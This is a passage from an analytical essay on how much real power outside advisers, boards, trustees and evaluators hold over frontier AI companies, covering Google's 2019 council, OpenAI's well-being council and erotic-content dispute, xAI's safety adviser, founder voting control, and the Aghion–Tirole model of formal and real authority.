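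Amodei has also called for legislation, but the five principles he proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) don't include a minimum safety budget. They do include speed limits on AI development, which could free up computing power but wouldn't require companies to spend any of it on safety research.

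## Advisory councils and individual advisers at Google, OpenAI and xAI

A safety team that is short of computing power can still run some experiments. An outside adviser usually can't run any, and has to rely on persuasion. Google, OpenAI and xAI have all taken advice from professors and researchers who had no vote, veto or budget, on terms that the companies mostly kept to themselves:

| | Remit | Pay | Access | Term |
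|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council, 2019 | Consider hard questions under Google's AI principles | Not announced | Four planned meetings | To the end of 2019 |
| DeepMind's ethics board, from 2014 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, from 2025 | Advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI | Not announced | Check-ins, recurring meetings and contact with product teams | Not announced |
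| Dan Hendrycks at xAI, from 2023 | Safety adviser, with no published details | $1, no equity | Not published | Not published |

No known document gives any of these advisers an information right.

### Google's council of March 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google's head of global affairs wrote that members would consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, "providing diverse perspectives to inform our work" (Walker, 2019).

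Five of the eight members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti (privacy and behavioral economics), Bubacarr Bah (mathematics), De Kai (language processing), Joanna Bryson (AI ethics) and Luciano Floridi (philosophy). The others were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

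Members would have had some say over what they discussed. According to NDTV, Walker told a conference that he wanted to "see what agenda they want to set". Google promised to publish a report summarizing the discussions, but didn't promise to follow the council's recommendations or explain why it rejected any.

The council never made any. Business Insider reported criticism of James's views on transgender people and immigrants almost immediately. Acquisti withdrew within days, saying the council wasn't the right forum for his work on fairness and rights. On April 1 a group of Google employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, as Fortune (2019) reported. More than 2,000 employees eventually signed it. Gibbens's appointment also annoyed some staff, who had spent much of the previous year objecting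 to Google's military work.

On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council. Walker added a note to his original post saying that the council couldn't "function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

Google had presumably included James to show that it was listening to conservatives as well as to its usual critics, a reasonable aim for a body meant to represent a range of views. But because the council had no powers, the dispute was about whom Google had honored with a seat. Google's employees, who had no formal power over the council, got it closed before its first meeting.

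### DeepMind's ethics board and its attempt to leave Google's control

The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that later became the core of Google DeepMind, wanted something much stronger than advice. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they got Google to agree to an ethics board. The board's membership was still secret five years later, when Google named its other council (Shead, 2019, *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council*).

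The ethics board reportedly met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, with Musk attending. A few months later, he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. The board doesn't appear to have met again in that form.

DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal form designed for nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that spring that the effort was over and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of the laboratory's work.

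The founders were in a weak position by then because Google owned DeepMind and was covering its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019 alone. Their best chance to get a binding right was before the sale, when they could still refuse it. MPower's lenders, by contrast, got their right to name directors while the company still needed their cash. DeepMind's founders did use their bargaining power in 2014, but apparently to get a board whose authority nobody outside the company could check.

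Google DeepMind now relies on its internal councils, which may be able to block some releases. Their members work for the company, so the councils lack the outside perspective that the 2019 council was supposed to provide.

### OpenAI's well-being council and sexual content in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced its council on October 14, 2025, a month after the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on young people. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* links the two in its headline. The inquiry may have led OpenAI to form the council sooner, though the company had already been consulting many of the members informally.

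In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI described the council members' job as advising the company, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. OpenAI would still make the decisions: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The eight members were David Bickham, Mathilde Cerioli, Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, Sara Johansen, David Mohr, Andrew Przybylski and Robert Ross. Most study how technology affects mental health or child development. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, criticized the lack of a suicide prevention expert. By then the council had met once, to get to know the teams it would advise.

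Within hours of the council's introduction, Sam Altman announced on X, without warning his staff, that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to verified adults. He later defended the plan by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

OpenAI briefed the council on the feature in January 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

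Some accounts call this a vote. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes it more carefully as a warning from all eight members. The distinction matters little in practice, because even a unanimous vote would not have bound OpenAI.

The members had good reason to worry about minors. At one point, OpenAI's age-estimation system was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, it would have misclassified about 12 million of them.

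OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again but said that the feature was still coming. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. According to Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a wire report, the company now wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

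The council got the outcome it wanted, but its objection was probably not the main reason. OpenAI kept working on the feature after the council unanimously objected in January. By late March, several other problems had become hard to ignore. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to train the models to write erotica without also producing illegal scenarios, employees questioned whether the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and investors saw a "relatively small upside" for a large risk to the company's reputation. The article suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

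The council may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve the plan. OpenAI said it wanted to research emotional attachment, which was one of the council's main objections, and staff who disliked the project could point to eight experts who agreed with them. The Wall Street Journal had also made the disagreement public before the decision, which probably made the plan less attractive to investors. The council's influence is hard to judge from outside because neither OpenAI nor the council has published the advice.

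### Dan Hendrycks at xAI

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, took advice from one researcher instead of a council. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Time recounts that he predicted in 2021, while still a doctoral student, that Musk would rejoin the effort to build safe AI in 2023, but not that Musk's company would make him its safety adviser. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, he held the role independently, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity.

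These terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because Hendrycks would not lose money, as a shareholder would, if a safety warning delayed an xAI product. But Musk also had no financial hold over Hendrycks to lose by ignoring him, and Hendrycks was easy to keep on for a dollar whether or not anyone took his advice. In November 2024 Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*).

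xAI hasn't published an account of who wrote its safety framework, so the extent of Hendrycks's part in it is uncertain. His research clearly shaped it, though. The version from August 2025 relies on tests that he helped create, including one for dangerous knowledge about weapons and one called MASK, which measures how often a model lies when it has a reason to. This is real influence. An adviser who can supply a ready-made test has a good chance of seeing the company use it.

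Hendrycks apparently had less influence over how strict the rules were or when xAI adopted them. Under the framework, a model could lie in up to half of the MASK cases and still be acceptable for release. xAI had published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but finished it about three months late. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a safety report. When researchers at rival companies criticized this, Hendrycks replied publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He was probably right, but xAI didn't publish results until the following month, so for several weeks outsiders had to rely mainly on his word.

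SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026. Some countries had recently blocked xAI's Grok chatbot because people were using it to make sexualized fake images of women (Fortune, 2026). Musk didn't mention Grok when he announced the merger. Eight days later Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led both research and safety at xAI, said he was leaving. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that half of the founding team had left. If Hendrycks's advice had been reaching the engineers through Ba, he would have needed another way to reach them.

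It isn't clear whether Hendrycks still advises the company, as there doesn't appear to be any public announcement that the role survived the merger or that it ended. At a conference in November 2026, he called for a pause in training the most advanced models, which would have to include xAI's. Another panelist, the entrepreneur Max Hodak, objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*.

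An employee takes a much bigger risk by raising concerns than Hendrycks does, since he could lose only his access and one dollar in pay. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had illegally fired him for raising concerns, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. xAI may have a good answer to his allegations.

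### Where founders hold the votes

An adviser whom the chief executive ignores might go to the board. How much this helps depends on who can remove the directors, and at SpaceX and Meta the chief executive can.

Shares with extra votes can let a founder control a company while owning a small part of it. If a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 86, with one vote each, the founder has 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, is in a similar position. He owns roughly an eighth of the shares and casts about 61% of the votes. The board can legally dismiss him, but he could then elect directors who would reappoint him.

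Musk appears to have even firmer control of SpaceX. Before its merger with xAI, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that he held about 79% of the votes. The merger changed the share count, but it probably did not reduce his control much, because he also owned a large part of xAI. Unless SpaceX has an agreement dividing up board seats, as Allegro did, Musk could replace more of his company's directors than Klaassen could.

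Alphabet, Google's parent company, is different because its founders no longer run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin sit on the board and together have slightly more than half of the votes, while Sundar Pichai is chief executive. The board can dismiss Pichai, and if it refused, the two founders could replace the directors. Each founder would need the votes of the other or of some public shareholders to do this. Someone who thinks Google DeepMind is about to do something dangerous can therefore appeal to people above the chief executive, though Page and Brin are easier to reach for someone who knows them.

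Shareholders other than Musk can do little to help an adviser at a company like SpaceX. Former OpenAI employees helped write a letter warning SpaceX's investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record, according to an article posted by Encode. Investors who found the letter convincing could pay less for the shares or not buy them. That might worry a company hoping to raise up to $75 billion, but it wouldn't give those investors the votes to replace Musk. At Anthropic, the founders have just over half of the general votes, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills most of the board seats.

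Founder control can also help an adviser, who at xAI would have to convince only Musk. In September 2026 Musk said that when so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models dangerous, "we should believe them" (quoted in Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). If he decided to slow xAI down, no shareholder could easily stop him. But he could change his mind just as quickly, and the adviser could then only try to persuade him again.

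### The case for having advisers

Advisers can affect a product long before a board would hear about it. When OpenAI was designing parental controls for ChatGPT, it asked several future members of its council which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. This advice is useful because a badly worded message could lead a frightened parent to make things worse. Directors won't vote on the wording of a notification, and a veto over releases is a clumsy way to improve it.

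Companies may also share more with someone who can't block them. Product teams might be guarded with colleagues who held a veto, and would probably be more guarded with outsiders they barely know.

An advisory body can also gain power later, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did within four months of being formed. Its members were already company directors, which made the change much easier than it would be for a council of professors.

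Advisers can't make a company follow their advice when doing so would cost it real money. OpenAI took advice on how to implement parental controls, which it had already decided to introduce. The disagreement over the erotic feature was about whether to offer it at all, and OpenAI told its experts in advance that their answer wouldn't change the plan. These are only two cases at one company, but they fit what one would expect when advisers have no power to block a decision.

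The company gets some benefit from the advisers' names whether or not it follows their advice. OpenAI announced its council with a list of the members' qualifications while regulators were asking about harm to children. A parent who read the announcement could reasonably have assumed that the members would have a say in anything as sensitive as sexual content. In October 2026 Cerioli, one of the original members, spoke about teenagers and AI on a panel at OpenAI's own forum (Langreo, 2026, *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures*). OpenAI's chief of global affairs moderated it. Cerioli did nothing wrong by taking part, and she may well have used the chance to push the company, but the audience had no way to know which of the council's recommendations OpenAI had turned down.

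A company could fix most of this with little effort by publishing the council's advice and its own reply, leaving out anything confidential. It could still disagree with the council, but the people who trusted the council would see the disagreement.

### Resigning in public

An adviser who cannot persuade a company can resign and explain why. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council was an early sign of trouble, although the employees' letter probably did more to end the council. No member of OpenAI's council is publicly known to have resigned over the erotic feature. They may have thought they could do more good by staying, and that judgment seems reasonable, since OpenAI shelved the feature two months later.

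The best recent evidence of what a resignation can do comes from an employee. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He was also leaving because companies weren't developing AI responsibly, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (ABC7, 2026), an Associated Press report. The post spread widely, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days.

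Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, the outside evaluator. He had planned to explain his decision later, but Coxon's post prompted him to do it that week. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. NPR reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) that within three days of Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei and Altman had both called for AI development to slow down, and that OpenAI would delay its share offering.

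That was a remarkable week for someone with no formal power, but its effect inside the companies is less clear. Legum thought Coxon had partly inspired Amodei's essay on slowing down, but called its proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Anthropic did give METR the close access that Amodei had called for, but METR's staff had already been working there since August.

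Coxon also had advantages most advisers don't. He had worked inside one of the most valuable companies in the world, he gave up his job there, and he spoke while OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was still fresh in people's minds. A professor who leaves a council after four meetings has seen less and given up less, so the public has less reason to pay attention. Even Jan Leike's public resignation didn't save his team at OpenAI.

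An adviser can also resign only once. They lose whatever access they had, and the company can choose a replacement who is less likely to cause trouble. Threatening to resign is probably more effective than resigning, especially if several members would leave together over the same decision. The threat works only if the company believes they would leave and the members learn about the decision while it can still be changed.

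## Which researchers hold which powers

Most AI safety researchers who work for frontier developers, or advise them, can point out a danger but can't stop a release or dismiss anyone. The table compares eight roles:

| Role | Removing the chief executive | Stopping a release | Information | Budget | Who can remove the holder | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation director on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Indirectly, by voting to replace the company's directors | Yes, with the committee | Nearly everything the company's board receives | The Foundation can demand resources from the company | Presumably the Foundation's board | Two formal requests for delay |
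| Anthropic trustee | Indirectly, by choosing directors | No, though some Risk Reports need the Trust's approval | Can request it, with exceptions | Can request resources | Presumably fellow trustees, at yearly elections | Filled four board seats |
| Anthropic director | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, by majority vote | Nearly all company records | Shared with the rest of the board | The Trust for four seats, mainly the founders for three | Approved new safety policies; no known vote against the chief executive |
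| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No | Apparently, by refusing approval | Internal test results and criticism | Monitors resources but doesn't allocate them | Presumably the chief executive or the board | No known refusal |
| Member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | No | Test results and safeguard reports | No | Presumably the chief executive or his delegate | No known dispute with the chief executive |
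| Research team leader | No | No | Own team's results, and what management shares | A share that management can cut | Management | OpenAI's Superalignment team was refused extra computing power |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | What the company agrees to show | None at the company | The company, by ending access | Anthropic found a missed incident while preparing for METR's review |
| Adviser | No | No | What management sends | No | The company | Eight advisers opposed erotic content in ChatGPT, which OpenAI later shelved |

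"No known" in the last column is weak evidence. The nonprofit law expert Ellen Aprill pointed out to Stokel-Walker that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed. A trustee or safety officer may have won arguments that nobody outside the company has heard about.

### Safety researchers, other academics and everyone else

| Role | AI safety researchers | Other academics | Others |
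|---|---|---|---|
| SSC | Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | None known | Members have included Paul Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman |
| Anthropic trustee, October 2026 | None | Ben Bernanke (economics), Christopher Stubbs (physics) | Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine |
| Anthropic director, October 2026 | Dario Amodei | None | Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |
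| Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, and Sam McCandlish before him | None | None |
| Safety Advisory Group | Names apparently not public | Names apparently not public | Names apparently not public |
| Research team leader | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | None | None |
| Outside evaluator | Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and others at METR | None known | None known |
| Adviser | Dan Hendrycks at xAI | Most of OpenAI's well-being council; five of the eight members of Google's 2019 council | The other three members of Google's council |

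Kolter and Christiano are the only safety researchers in this table who can vote to stop a release without being part of the company's management.

At Anthropic, four co-founders who have published safety research share control of the founders' votes. Two of them, Amodei and Chris Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Christiano and three others. The other two, Kaplan and McCandlish, are better known for showing how models improve with size. But Amodei and Kaplan also help run the company, so neither is an independent check on it.

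The academics among Anthropic's trustees come from other fields. Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for his research on banks and financial crises, according to Anthropic. Kahn reports that Stubbs has written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can answer the same question differently each time. Both subjects are relevant to a trustee's job, but neither helps much in working out whether a model is hiding something. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

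Most of the specialists therefore produce evidence, while people from other backgrounds hold most of the votes. This can work well, since directors don't need to run safety tests themselves, but it works badly if the evidence never reaches the directors.

### Formal and real authority

A committee with a veto may approve nearly everything management proposes, even if its members are honest and brave. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain this by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An overseer with formal authority can always overrule management, but has little reason to if management knows far more and both want roughly the same things.

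In their model, an overseer and a manager can choose one of several projects or none. At first, neither knows which projects are good, and some are bad enough that neither would choose at random. The manager learns what every project is worth with probability e, and the overseer does so with probability E. There are three possible results:

- **The overseer is informed** and picks its own favorite. The probability is E.
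- **Only the manager is informed**, and the overseer approves the manager's proposal. The probability is (1 − E)e.
- **Neither is informed**, so nothing happens. The probability is (1 − E)(1 − e).

Suppose the manager is informed 80% of the time, so e = 0.8:

| | E = 0.1 | E = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides | 10% | 60% |
| Manager's proposal prevails | 72% | 32% |
| Nothing happens | 18% | 8% |

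The overseer has exactly the same veto in both columns. Being better informed cuts the manager's share of decisions by more than half.

The overseer might have chosen many of the approved projects itself. In a simple version of the model, α is the probability that the overseer and the manager prefer the same project. If α is 0.75, the overseer approves a project it wouldn't have chosen in a quarter of the cases where the manager prevails. This is 18% of all decisions when E is 0.1 and 8% when E is 0.6.

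The SSC's members are part-time, so it probably has a low E for many technical questions, though Christiano's appointment should raise it. METR may have known more than Anthropic's outside directors about how fast the company's research was accelerating, but it had no formal authority to act.

Time pressure makes the problem worse. Aghion and Tirole find that an overseer investigates less when a product will soon be obsolete, because each day of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If new models then arrive faster, part-time directors will have less time to check each one. Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a manager might delay a proposal the overseer would dislike, to leave less time for checking, so a request for approval the night before a launch deserves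 extra suspicion.

A veto can also make management less open. In the model, the manager volunteers information only if the overseer's favorite project would give the manager more than a fraction e of the benefit of the manager's own favorite, which means more than 80% when e = 0.8. Otherwise the manager does better by keeping quiet and hoping for approval. An overseer with a veto therefore needs a right to information that doesn't depend on management's goodwill.

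### Where the example is too simple

The table keeps e at 0.8 however closely the overseer checks. In the full model, closer checking discourages the manager from investigating, because the overseer is more likely to overrule whatever the manager finds.

Suppose the manager's cost of investigating rises with the square of the manager's effort, e. When E rises from 0.1 to 0.6, e falls from 0.8 to about 0.36. The manager then prevails in 14% of cases, compared with 32% if e had stayed at 0.8, and nothing happens in 26%.

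Aghion and Tirole write the overseer's expected payoff as EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating, where B is the value of the overseer's favorite project. If α is 0.75, and ignoring that cost, closer checking raises the payoff from 0.64B to 0.84B if the manager works just as hard as before, but only to about 0.71B if the manager responds by doing less, so about two-thirds of the gain disappears. These numbers are invented, but the concern is real, because if a committee redoes every safety test, the engineers who know the model best may put less work into their own tests.

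This applies to the search for good options, but not to cases where everyone already knows which action is wrong, as when a team skips a required review. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking simply makes people behave better in such cases. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval was one of them.

The basic model also assumes that an uninformed overseer would rather approve the manager's proposal than do nothing. That is a poor assumption for AI, because releasing a dangerous model could be much worse than releasing nothing. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that if one option would do real harm and the manager can prove which options are safe, the overseer can refuse to approve anything until it sees the proof.

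OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) seems to have used its authority to ask for evidence before releases. Kolter testified that it had often delayed releases by asking for more data, which it can do without knowing in advance what is wrong. But the committee has to be able to check the evidence. If only OpenAI's staff can interpret a test result, the committee is still relying on their word.

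The basic model assumes that every decision leaves both sides willing to stay, but when OpenAI's directors used their formal authority in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The manager in the model also cannot dismiss the overseer, whereas OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate decides each year whether to reappoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Finally, people in the model learn either everything or nothing, but METR came away from Anthropic with a rough estimate of how much the company had sped up.

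### Which power would have changed the result?

One way to compare the powers is to imagine giving people in each case a power they lacked.

The power to fire the chief executive would have added little in most of these cases. OpenAI's board already had it when the Superalignment team was asking for computing power, but no board would dismiss a chief executive over one team's share of computing power. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate acts without approval and reversing the decision is so disruptive that the superior does it only when the stakes outweigh the disruption. Their political example is impeachment.

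This power is also awkward to use on a small board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, as chair of the board. The directors chosen by the Trust would be trying to remove one founder at a meeting that another would normally lead.

They would also need all four of the Trust's seats filled. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of its board, well before the September 2027 deadline. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elected the promised majority. That majority had lasted only until Jay Kreps resigned in May.

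A veto would have helped more often. With one, OpenAI's well-being council could have settled the dispute over erotic content in January 2026, using the arguments it already had. Nobody would have lost a job, and OpenAI could have proposed the feature again later with better age checks. The SSC's requests for delay also reportedly met no resistance, unlike the firing of Sam Altman. But without earlier information, a veto wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

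Information had effects in more of the cases, nearly always through someone else, but it was not enough to stop a release in any of them. Sutskever passed Mira Murati's screenshots to the outside directors. Helen Toner's request for evidence exposed missing safety approvals. METR's questions led Anthropic's staff to find the fourth security incident.

A protected budget would have made the biggest difference to Superalignment, which might then have run the experiments it had planned. The budget would not have let the team stop anyone else's project.

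If a safety researcher could have only one of these powers, a veto would probably be the best choice. Its holder can refuse to approve a model until the company provides evidence, so a veto can also produce information. An evaluator who has information but no veto has to persuade someone with authority to act. Information is a stronger choice when the evaluator can take it to a willing director or regulator, and a published finding can influence several companies at once. The power to fire is still useful as a backup in case a chief executive ignores the veto.

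### Making a veto hard to ignore or remove

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) think it would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, because the company controls the board. A company can give an external board binding powers through a contract, but the board can't physically make the company obey. They expect the worst legal consequence for the company to be liability for breaking the contract.

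The only ethics board found to have binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts. It had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, which Meta paid several years in advance through a trust so that it couldn't threaten to cut off funding after an unwelcome ruling. The SSC has no known staff, although its power is potentially much more consequential.

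Schuett and colleagues also argue that removing a board member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and that members should never be removed over a disagreement about a decision. Neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is known to have that protection.

They warn that a company may withhold information from its ethics board or bury it in long documents, perhaps without meaning to. They advise comparing several sources, including internal auditors and a few trusted employees. They also see a risk that other teams will check less carefully if they assume the board will catch their mistakes, which would be dangerous if the board can do only a quick check.

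Advisers without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by resigning together. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues count that board as a failure. Even a mass resignation doesn't guarantee the next group more authority, and Axon later set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products.

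A company may also weaken a power after granting it. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita studies unequal voting rights and companies' duties to people other than shareholders, and Anthropic's structure combines the two.

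The powers in the first table differ a lot in how easily a company could take them away. At one extreme, an agreement with California protects the SSC's veto. At the other, OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate can approve changes to the Safety Advisory Group's role.

Unequal voting rights can make a commitment last longer by keeping outside investors from dropping it, but the commitment then depends on the people with the extra votes. These rights protect Anthropic's founders from shareholders who want faster profits, but they would also protect a founder who had stopped caring about safety.

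### The US government's veto in June 2026

The US government has already used a veto that no one at Anthropic could waive. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both late that night, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

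The order covered only foreign nationals, but every customer lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach people who shouldn't have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

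For more than two weeks, Amodei could not put the models back on sale, and neither could the Trust or the founders through their votes. There is no public record of anyone in the eight roles taking a released model off the market. The SSC's two formal requests for delay are the closest comparison.

The government's veto was powerful but badly suited to judging safety. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, but a model that is dangerous in foreign hands may be just as dangerous in American ones. The Commerce Department also had what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but it is unclear how much it knew about the models when it acted.

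In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would need people who can read a safety test and say when it is wrong, and many of these people currently work for the AI companies or depend on them for access.
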